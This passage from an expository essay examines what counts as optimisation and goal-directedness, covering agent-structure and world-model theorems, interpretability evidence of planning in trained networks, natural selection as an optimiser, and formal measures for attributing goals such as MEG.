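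Ideally, one could calculate the least agent structure a policy must have from how long it ran, how far it fell short of ideal performance and how long its description was. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the quantities lack definitions. He would also be pleased if someone disproved it by finding a policy that performs robustly well with no agent structure.

Requiring robustness is another way to exclude tables, and *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, from Dovetail's fellowship, proves a small theorem based on this idea. The policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and the environment keeps growing. Good performance in any one finite environment doesn't rule out a table, since a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. But a table eventually runs out of rows, and then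 it always takes the same default action. If a policy's performance keeps growing faster than that of any policy that always takes the same action, it can't be a table.

The theorem then shows that the automaton must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions. A machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is even has such loops. It needs only two states and works for strings of any length, while a table works only for strings up to the length of its longest entry. The theorem therefore lets us infer real structure from behaviour, but this machine is not an agent, and the fellowship's post acknowledges that loops fall far short of agency.

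### What a capable agent must know

A stronger theorem covers world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assume that the agent is deterministic, sees the state fully and has at least two actions. Each goal is a sequence of at most n steps, or a set of alternative sequences of that kind. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

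From such an agent's choices alone, one can work out the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is at most 10% worse than the best, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of up to 10,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose each pull of a lever releases a ball with some unknown probability. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. Pressing left wins if at most k balls come out, and pressing right wins if more than k do. If the true probability is 0.7, "more than 6" wins 65% of the time and "at most 7" wins 62%, so the best agent presses right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred pulls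 would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The reconstruction still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

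*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2. Some such limit is needed because an agent that knows nothing about the lever can toss a coin to choose its button and win half of all these bets, which is at least half as often as the best agent.

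*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be expected to be competent at every goal in a large world. It claims only that an agent has a world model of the transitions that matter to what it does well. Where the agent does poorly, the cause could be a wrong model or bad planning with a correct one.

None of this implies search. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent produces its choices, so it also applies to a giant lookup table. If the table's entries are good enough, someone can reconstruct the environment from them, although no part of the table is a model and nothing in it compares options. The theorem also shows nothing about the agent's values, because the goal comes from outside.

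### Looking inside trained networks

Whether a particular network searches is a question for experiments on its internals. The network in a chess program can choose a move in a single pass, without the explicit search that the program usually runs as well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the program Leela Chess Zero on puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. They found that altering its internal activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from that activity, identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but the experiments didn't test whether it compares several lines, as search would require.

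The evidence from Sokoban comes closer. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network whose designers had given it no planning algorithm. Their probes could read from its activity where it would move and where it would push the boxes. When they altered that activity to contain a different route, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared in training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra computation before acting. They think the process strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used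 a similar network's plan to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

For language models, the best-known example is a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model wrote any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The model evidently fixes on an ending and writes towards it. It has more than one candidate available, but the experiment doesn't show that it scores them against an objective.

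Researchers don't yet know how common search is among trained networks. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training may favour search because difficult tasks require complicated behaviour, and a search procedure is a compact way to produce it. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that the programs gradient descent finds are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. It treats search as a matter of degree: the more candidates a process evaluates before returning the best, the more it searches. On that scale, the Sokoban networks are evidence that training sometimes produces search, while the chess and rhyme results show planning that may involve very little search.

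### Does the training method matter?

Gradient descent finds a network by following a slope, but guessing can also find one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, did this with small training sets. Their guess-and-check procedure drew all of a network's weights at random, checked whether the network classified every training example correctly, and started again if it didn't. This is about as pure as selection gets, because earlier guesses have no effect on later ones. Yet the accepted networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

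The method works only for small problems. If a random network had an even chance of labelling each example correctly, independently of the others, finding one that labelled ten examples correctly would take about a thousand guesses on average, and thirty examples would take about a billion. For small problems, the experiment suggests that networks perform well on new examples largely because their design makes certain kinds of function common among their possible weights, and less because of the method used to find the weights.

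Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared randomly found and trained networks of different sizes, again with few examples. Making the networks deeper hurt both kinds similarly, which suggests that the cause was their design. Making them wider helped, and Peleg and Hein attributed that benefit to gradient descent. The method therefore affects the result in some cases, even when two networks fit the training examples equally well. Both experiments measured accuracy on new examples, but networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so neither experiment settles whether guessing would produce searching networks as often as gradient descent does.

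## Natural selection as a test of the definitions

Gradient descent lowers a loss that a programmer chose, but nobody chose an objective for natural selection, and no part of the process represents one. It has still produced eyes and wings. Yudkowsky wanted one term to cover both natural selection and minds, so selection is a good test of what each definition requires.

Two claims about natural selection are easy to confuse. The first is that it is an optimisation process, which moves populations up some ordering. The second is that organisms are optimal, meaning no available alternative would serve them better. Neither claim implies the other, because a population can improve steadily and still be far from the best possible, and a trait can be the best available by accident. The philosopher Samir Okasha draws a similar distinction in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), between treating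 selection as if it were an agent choosing among variants and treating the organisms it produces as agents.

### How small a target is

In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated how rarely random proteins have one useful property, the ability to bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that they made about 10¹² random chains of 80 amino acids and attached each one to the messenger RNA that encoded it. (*Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, puts the number at 6 trillion.) They passed the mixture through a column with ATP fixed inside it, kept whatever stuck, and used the attached RNA to make more of those chains. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the chains bound to the column. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random chain in 10¹¹ binds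 ATP.

If all sequences are equally likely by default, a chain that binds ATP scores log₂ 10¹¹, or 36.5 bits, because about one chain in 10¹¹ binds it. There are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible chains, so roughly 10⁹³ of them bind ATP. Finding one particular chain would score 346 bits.

The proportion of binders rose from one in 10¹¹ to 6.2% over eight rounds, a six-billionfold increase, or about 17-fold per round on average. The experimenters did the selecting, and they introduced no deliberate mutations in those rounds, so the library had to contain the successful chains from the start. At one in 10¹¹, a library of 6 trillion chains would contain about 60 binders. After mutation and further selection, 34% of the chains bound to the column.

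The estimate of 36.5 bits may be too low. Brem points out that the chains from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to hold on to the ATP, so 10¹¹ chains might not include even one that works alone.

The score also depends on the default. Schnettler, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase from a library*, looked for a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, which is a harder function than binding. They found one after screening only about 4.4 million clones, because their library consisted of variants of a protein designed to fold into a stable shape, which random chains rarely do. Measured against that library, the harder function scores at most about 22 bits. New proteins in nature usually start as altered copies of old ones, so 36.5 bits doesn't measure what selection achieved in any actual lineage.

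In 2003, Szostak proposed a general version of this calculation, which he called "functional information". It amounts to Yudkowsky's formula applied to sequences ranked by how well they perform a function and treated as equally likely. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a law of nature that a system's functional information increases when there is selection for function. They apply it to stars and minerals as well as to life. Applying the law requires specifying the function, which is hard to do for natural selection.

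### What selection moves upwards

The obvious candidate for what natural selection optimises is fitness, an organism's expected number of offspring. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Suppose half of an asexual population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves two. Mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Two thirds of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, so the mean rises to 1.67. When generations are separate, as here, the increase is the variance divided by the mean, or 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection never lowers mean fitness.

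Natural selection can lower a population's mean fitness, as a prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs, and each is either a cooperator or a defector. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. If the share of cooperators is x, cooperators average 3x offspring and defectors average 1 + 4x, which is always more, so defectors spread. The population's mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

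George Price explained in 1972 how Fisher's theorem could hold in such cases. Price read Fisher as describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies, with each gene's effect on fitness held constant. Fisher attributed all other change to the environment, and he counted the rest of the population as part of a gene's environment. One generation of the prisoner's dilemma, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, shows the two parts separately.

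| Population | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cooperators | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| One third cooperators, with the old fitnesses | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| One third cooperators, with their actual fitnesses | 1 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

The variance is 0.5625, and dividing it by the mean of 2.25 gives a predicted gain of 0.25, which is the difference between the first two rows. But the loss of cooperators lowers the fitness of both types, so the mean falls by 0.36. Price concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had thought. It guarantees movement towards what is fitter in the present population, which may not be fitter in the population that results.

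Mean fitness can fall under natural selection even if every genotype's fitness is constant, so selection doesn't always increase it. The statistician P. A. P. Moran proved this in 1964 for fitness that depends on two genes together. In a simplified case, each organism has one copy of each gene, A or a for the first and B or b for the second. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mixed combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If its members mate at random, and offspring take each gene from either parent, a quarter of the next generation has a mixed combination and the mean drops to 0.875. Selection then removes some of the mixed combinations, but mating produces more, and a generation later the mean is 0.84. In a real population, chance would eventually make either AB or ab more common, and that combination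 would probably take over and restore the mean.

Sometimes no ordering works. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described side-blotched lizards whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates successfully against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak into the large territories of orange ones. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, so the frequencies cycle. If a cycle returns the population exactly to where it began, the population can't have moved up any ordering at every step. Selection acts throughout such a cycle, but on Altair's definition it hasn't optimised anything.

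### Do individuals maximise fitness?

The biologist Alan Grafen accepts that mean fitness can fall, but he argues that selection leads individuals to behave as if each were trying to maximise its own fitness. For behaviour that affects relatives, the quantity is inclusive fitness, which gives weight to the effects on them. In a population of defectors, for example, mean fitness is as low as it can be, but each member does the best it can given the others, since a lone cooperator would leave no offspring.

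Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to prove links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour. Every individual behaves optimally if and only if selection isn't changing any gene's frequency and no new strategy from the available set would spread.

The second condition in that converse is very demanding. Suppose one copy of a gene protects against malaria but two copies cause severe anaemia, as with the sickle-cell gene. Suppose also that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. Selection stops changing the gene's frequency when it reaches one in nine. Mean fitness is then 0.911, the highest this gene can make it, but only about 20% of individuals have the best genotype. This is the reverse of the defectors' case, in which each individual does its best but the mean is as low as possible.

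This doesn't refute Grafen's theorem, because a new gene that gave everyone the protection without the anaemia would spread, though such a gene may never appear. Okasha and the philosopher Jonathan Birch object that Grafen's links don't show that selection takes populations to the optimum. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), Birch separates claims about the endpoint of selection from claims about its direction, and claims about a population's mean from claims about individuals. He argues that neither Fisher's theorem, as Price read it, nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. The examples above support him, because selection maximises different things in different examples,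 and nothing in one of them.

*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (Lloyd, 2025) gives a principle of this conditional kind. Lloyd assumes that organisms reproduce in proportion to the free energy (energy available to do work) that they can convert into work. They convert more when their behaviour better matches the probabilities of their energy source's states. Suppose the source is in one state 80% of the time and another 20%. One strain's behaviour matches those probabilities, while a second strain behaves as if the states were equally likely. By Lloyd's formula, the first strain gains on the second by about 21% a round, and after 36 rounds its numbers relative to the second have typically grown a thousandfold. The population as a whole changes according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Selection moves it towards more accurate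 implicit models because the source's probabilities don't depend on which strain is common. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an organism has to suit the other organisms, which change as selection proceeds.

### Measuring selection without a goal

One can also measure how much selection affects outcomes without deciding what it improves. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the probabilities of different outcomes under selection with their probabilities in a neutral population, where mutation and chance operate but no genotype is fitter than another. They measure the difference with the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, the version that seemed preferable for Garrabrant's measure. Nobody can remove selection from the actual world, so the neutral population supplies the default distribution.

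If selection fixes the nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at n sites, it accumulates 2n bits, since each site has four possibilities. Weaker selection accumulates less. If one of two variants would be present with probability 0.5 without selection, and selection raises this to 0.9, it accumulates 0.53 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ sites, so it could hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of this kind, but much of the sequence is partly random, and Hledík and colleagues expect the actual figure to be far lower. They also prove that the gain in each generation can't exceed a limit that depends on the population's size and on how much its members vary in fitness.

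This solves the problem of the default, but a departure from neutrality isn't necessarily an improvement. Selection that makes defectors universal scores as many bits as selection that makes an equally improbable beneficial gene universal. Hledík and colleagues mention a quantity called free fitness, which combines expected log-fitness with a penalty for departing from the neutral distribution. Free fitness rises over time under some assumptions, but those assumptions have to exclude the prisoner's dilemma, where fitness falls as the departure grows.

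### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, he and his colleagues move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a limited supply of glucose. Before the next transfer, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers regularly freeze samples, so they can thaw the ancestors and let them compete with their descendants.

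Fitness measured in this way has risen in all twelve populations. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed. They have become better at outgrowing the ancestor under these conditions, but their number of descendants per day has hardly changed, because the daily transfer fixes it at about a hundredfold growth.

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. Zachary Blount and colleagues then restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. The ability evolved again only in some of the restarts that began with cells from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

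The other eleven populations make it implausible that selection had been heading for citrate use all along, though someone who saw only the successful population might conclude that it had. Higher competitive fitness was the repeatable result, and using citrate was one way of getting it. But in a study published in 2016, another laboratory selected directly for citrate use and within 100 generations obtained dozens of mutants that could use it. Whether an outcome is repeatable therefore depends on the conditions as well as the organism.

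The twelve populations show that selection reaches a similar result despite different random mutations, but because they all had the same ancestor, they don't show that it does so from many starting points, which Flint's definition requires. Michael Travisano and colleagues tested that in 1995. They took bacteria from the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, when they differed greatly in how well they grew on another sugar, maltose, and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations. Most of the differences in fitness disappeared, so selection did reach a similar fitness from different starting points, but differences in cell size largely persisted.

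### Which definitions include selection

Natural selection counts as optimisation under Yudkowsky's measure if somebody supplies an ordering and a default. The neutral model can supply the default, but the person judging still has to choose the ordering, and the figure of 36.5 bits depends on choosing ATP binding as the criterion. Altair's definition needs only an ordering, and one can nearly always be found afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, selection moves the population up an ordering by share of defectors, but this means only that defectors spread. An ordering explains something if it also predicts new cases, as competitive fitness did when Travisano's bacteria were moved to maltose.

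Flint's definition fits a population that returns to the same narrow range of traits after mutation or a change in numbers pushes it away. It fits Lenski's bacteria less well. Their fitness is still rising, though ever more slowly, and the best-fitting curve has no ceiling, so they have no small target set to reach, like the traveller who always wants to go faster. The target could be a threshold, such as growing 50% faster than the ancestor, but the bacteria passed that level and their fitness kept rising. The lizards have no fixed target either, though a cycle that re-formed after a disturbance could serve as one.

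Taken literally, the structural definition excludes natural selection. Mutation and reproduction search among genotypes, but nothing in a population explicitly represents fitness and scores the genotypes by it. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless use evolution as an analogy for training, with humans as the mesa-optimisers. To include selection, they would have to drop the requirement of an explicit objective or count differences in reproduction as scoring. The second option would weaken the requirement considerably, since almost any process in which some things outlast others could then count as scoring them.

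### Spandrels and the case against optimal organisms

None of these definitions requires the result to be the best possible. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked biologists who assumed that the results of natural selection usually were. Their famous example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Between the arches are tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, which are decorated with mosaics. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets such spaces, and the artists made use of them, but the mosaics fit so beautifully that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels for them.

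Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake. In their view, biologists divided an organism into traits, assumed that each had a function, and explained any imperfection as a compromise between functions. When one such explanation failed, they tried another, so no evidence could count against the assumption that some explanation of this kind was true. They neglected alternatives such as chance, developmental constraints, and side effects of selection on other traits.

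Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990) that an optimality model tests hypotheses about which strategies are possible, what drawbacks they have and how they affect fitness. It assumes that organisms are optimal and doesn't test this. In the dung flies Parker studied, for example, a male fertilises more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds fewer, and he also needs time to find another female. From measurements of the eggs fertilised and the search time, Parker calculated that the best mating duration was about 41 minutes, while the males mated for about 36.

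The close match supports Parker's account of the gains and losses. If the match had been bad, he would have revised that account rather than concluded that male dung flies mate badly. The reply therefore justifies using such models but does not test the second claim. It answers the complaint about endless stories only if each revised model makes a new prediction that could fail.

### The width of an insect's lens

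In *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), the physicist William Bialek sets a stricter standard. He argues that anyone who claims an organism is optimal should state exactly what it maximises and what limits it, then compare its measured performance with the theoretical maximum. Ideally, the theory has no adjustable numbers that could be changed to make it fit the data.

His classic example is the compound eye of an insect, which consists of many small lenses on a roughly spherical surface. If the lenses have width d and the head has radius R, neighbouring lenses point in directions that differ by an angle of about d/R. Narrower lenses therefore give a finer image. But light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which blurs each lens's view by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength, so narrower lenses also give a blurrier one. The best compromise is where the two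 angles are equal:

d/R = λ/d, so d = √(λR).

For green light (wavelength 0.0005 mm) and a head radius of 1 mm, this gives 0.022 mm, or 22 micrometres. The combined angle in the table is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two angles.

| Lens width (micrometres) | Angle between lenses | Blur from diffraction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6° | 2.9° | 2.9° |
| 22 | 1.3° | 1.3° | 1.8° |
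| 40 | 2.3° | 0.7° | 2.4° |

Horace Barlow tested the idea in 1952 on insects of many sizes from a Cambridge museum. He found that lens width does increase with the square root of head radius. Richard Feynman later made the same calculation for a single species of bee, and the lenses were within about 10% of the predicted width.

Barlow's comparison is the stronger evidence, because a pattern across species is less likely to arise by accident than one rough match. By the formula used for the table, a lens that is 10% too wide makes the combined angle only about 1% worse, so one rough match doesn't show that selection tuned the width precisely. If lenses grew in proportion to the head, as they might if development constrained them, a head four times as large would have lenses four times as wide. The theory predicts lenses twice as wide, and Barlow found that pattern.

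The theory also predicts where it will fail. In dim light, wider lenses are better because they collect more light, and in fast flight, motion blurs the image whatever the lens width. Large, slow insects that fly at midday should therefore come closest to the limit, and Bialek reports that they broadly do. Unlike the excuses that Gould and Lewontin complained about, these exceptions follow from the physics, so we can predict which insects will depart from the rule.

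Bialek's second example is a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to motion. From its response to a single movement, an observer can tell a shift of 0.12° from one of 0.24° about 75% of the time. That 0.12° difference is about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors. Noise in the receptors and blur in the lenses limit how well any neuron could do this, and for about the first 30 milliseconds the fly's neuron performs within a factor of two of that limit. This is impressive, but calling the neuron optimal would be a much stronger claim.

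Bialek regards Gould and Lewontin's argument as a caution, not an objection. He notes that it contains no equations and almost no numbers, and suggests looking for a problem that is hard to solve. Surfaces of many shapes could display the mosaics, but few could support the dome, so the spandrels may well be an excellent solution to the harder problem. Looking for the harder problem helps biologists choose between possible functions, but they can still easily pick the wrong one. Bialek also admits that we can't tell from evolutionary theory whether to expect optimality. Cells that detect single photons let an animal see in near darkness, but they use more energy than most other cells in the body, and nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit.

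### Flat landscapes

Another reason for doubt is that individuals of one species differ widely in the strengths of the connections between their neurons and in the number of copies of each protein in their cells. If performance depended sensitively on such quantities, most individuals would be far from the optimum. Biologists often picture performance as height in a landscape, with the adjustable quantities as the horizontal directions. In a rugged landscape, small steps uphill usually end on a minor peak, and a slight move away from the highest peak sharply lowers performance.

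Bialek argues that many real landscapes are much flatter near the top. He and his colleagues calculated how much information an array of 1,141 light receptors would capture from natural scenes. A regular lattice, like the one in an insect's eye, captured the most. But over a wide range of conditions, receptors scattered completely at random captured only a few percent less, so the irregular arrangement in the human retina loses very little information.

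The reason is that some combinations of changes affect performance far more than others. Near a peak, the loss of performance from moving a distance x in one direction is about ½sx², where s is the stiffness in that direction. If the stiffness is 1, a loss of 0.01 allows a move of 0.14. If it is 0.0001, the same loss allows a move of 14. Bialek and his colleagues found stiffnesses spread over many orders of magnitude in models of fly embryos, crab neurons and artificial networks. When a system has many adjustable quantities and its stiffnesses are spread out like this, its average performance can be arbitrarily close to the maximum while the quantities still vary a great deal. Not every complicated system has this pattern, since an artificial network trained on images with random labels lacked it.

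Variation is therefore weaker evidence against optimality than it seemed. Flat landscapes would also make good solutions easier for selection to find, which is one reason to distrust arguments against evolution based on the "no free lunch" theorems, since those theorems average over all possible landscapes. But flatness also weakens the evidence in favour of selection. Bialek himself says that maximisation has little predictive power if random mechanisms already perform well. In the receptor example, once the spacing and the blur are set, a random arrangement is within a few percent of the best. If random arrangements are the default, an irregular retina that performs about as well as a typical one of them scores only about one bit, however close it comes to the optimum.

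## When a goal may be attributed to a system

A physicist who calculates the best width for an insect's lens assumes that the eye is for seeing sharply. Every definition of optimisation so far needs such an assumption, stated as an ordering, a target or an objective function. If people may choose the goal after seeing a system's behaviour, they can make any system count as perfectly effective at reaching it.

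Every system maximises some utility function, so calling a system effective relative to some goal excludes nothing. This is the triviality problem. For any system, we can choose a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A stone lying on a beach, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to every future in which it stays where it is and 0 to every other future. If a child then throws it into the sea, we can replace that function with one that assigns 1 to lying on the beach until a child comes and flying into the sea afterwards. A function that rates all outcomes equally also works for any system, since no behaviour can then do better than any other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that any proposed measure needs a way round this problem.

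Attributing a goal to a system is even harder when its beliefs are also unknown. Suppose a mouse turns left at a fork. It may want cheese and expect to find it on the left, or it may dislike cheese and expect to find it on the right. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

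### The intentional stance and the length of a description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, from the intentional stance, which predicts it by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

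*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and not another path, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. By this standard, the stone on the beach has no goal worth mentioning, because "it stays put" predicts everything that "it wants to stay put" does.

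Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. They describe an agent by a utility function, together with a model of its environment and the assumption that it usually takes the best action. In the general version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its prior probability. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

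P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all agent descriptions, weighted by their priors, and D is the same average over device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons. The table shows their results converted into bits of surprise, so the lower figure in each row marks the better description.

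| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

Guessing evenly among the four possible moves would take 200 bits over 100 steps, so neither description really fits the random triangle. The third row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon in that row was hard to reach, and a purely reactive device would rarely have got there.

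The calculation limits or penalises the goals an agent may have, because otherwise some goal would fit any behaviour. Its results depend on how this is done. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. One might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals the calculation considered. Another triangle set off for one balloon and then went to a different one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. If agents could change goals at every step without penalty, a series of goals could explain any path.

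The general version has a deeper problem because it allows any computer program to describe a device, including "work out which action best serves this goal, and take it". This program is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planning procedure, which is the same for every goal, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This could favour agent descriptions too much, because their planning is not penalised, so they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length. The theory does not establish that doubling is the right correction.

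### Whether the system would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to comparing descriptions. First, when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it. Second, the comparison considers only what the system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when it is optimal only by accident. The paper's example is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. This isn't the best example, since "it stays where it is" is as short as any description of a goal, but a complicated mechanism could also fit a simple goal by luck.

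"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is something that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but one time in four it slips on ice and slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

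Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Either change makes left the better choice, and both together make right the better choice again. The cheese explains the mouse's choices if the mouse learns of each change and switches accordingly, but not if it always goes right. Each change has to last for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it.

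This test excludes the stone. Fitting a utility function to what the stone did doesn't change what it would do under other conditions, and a rock in a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes the thermostat, which returned a room to its set temperature in the discussion of disturbances. In Levine's example, somebody connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, and it calls for more cooling as the room gets colder.

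However, the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if heaters had cooled rooms. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which no longer changes. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goal-directedness. The same reasoning would apply to a bottle cap together with its makers, who would have made it wider for wider bottles. Whether a system counts as an agent thus depends on where one draws its boundary.

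Whether a goal may be attributed to a system also depends on how one draws the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that essentially the same situation can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the model that includes them.

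### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The alternative in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It gives a number instead of a yes or no. For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

The sum covers all the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The policies π* are predictions of how something pursuing U would behave. There is one for each level of expected utility it could achieve, and each is as random as that level allows. The formula takes the accuracy of the policy that best predicts the system's actions and subtracts the accuracy of guessing evenly among the options.

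Suppose a system faces one choice between two options and takes the better one 90% of the time. The best prediction of its behaviour also gives the better option a probability of 90%. In base-2 logarithms, that prediction's average accuracy is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. Giving each option 50% scores log₂ ½ = −1, so the MEG is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. The MEG would be 0 if the system took the better option half the time, and 1 bit if it always took it. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give a MEG of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does.

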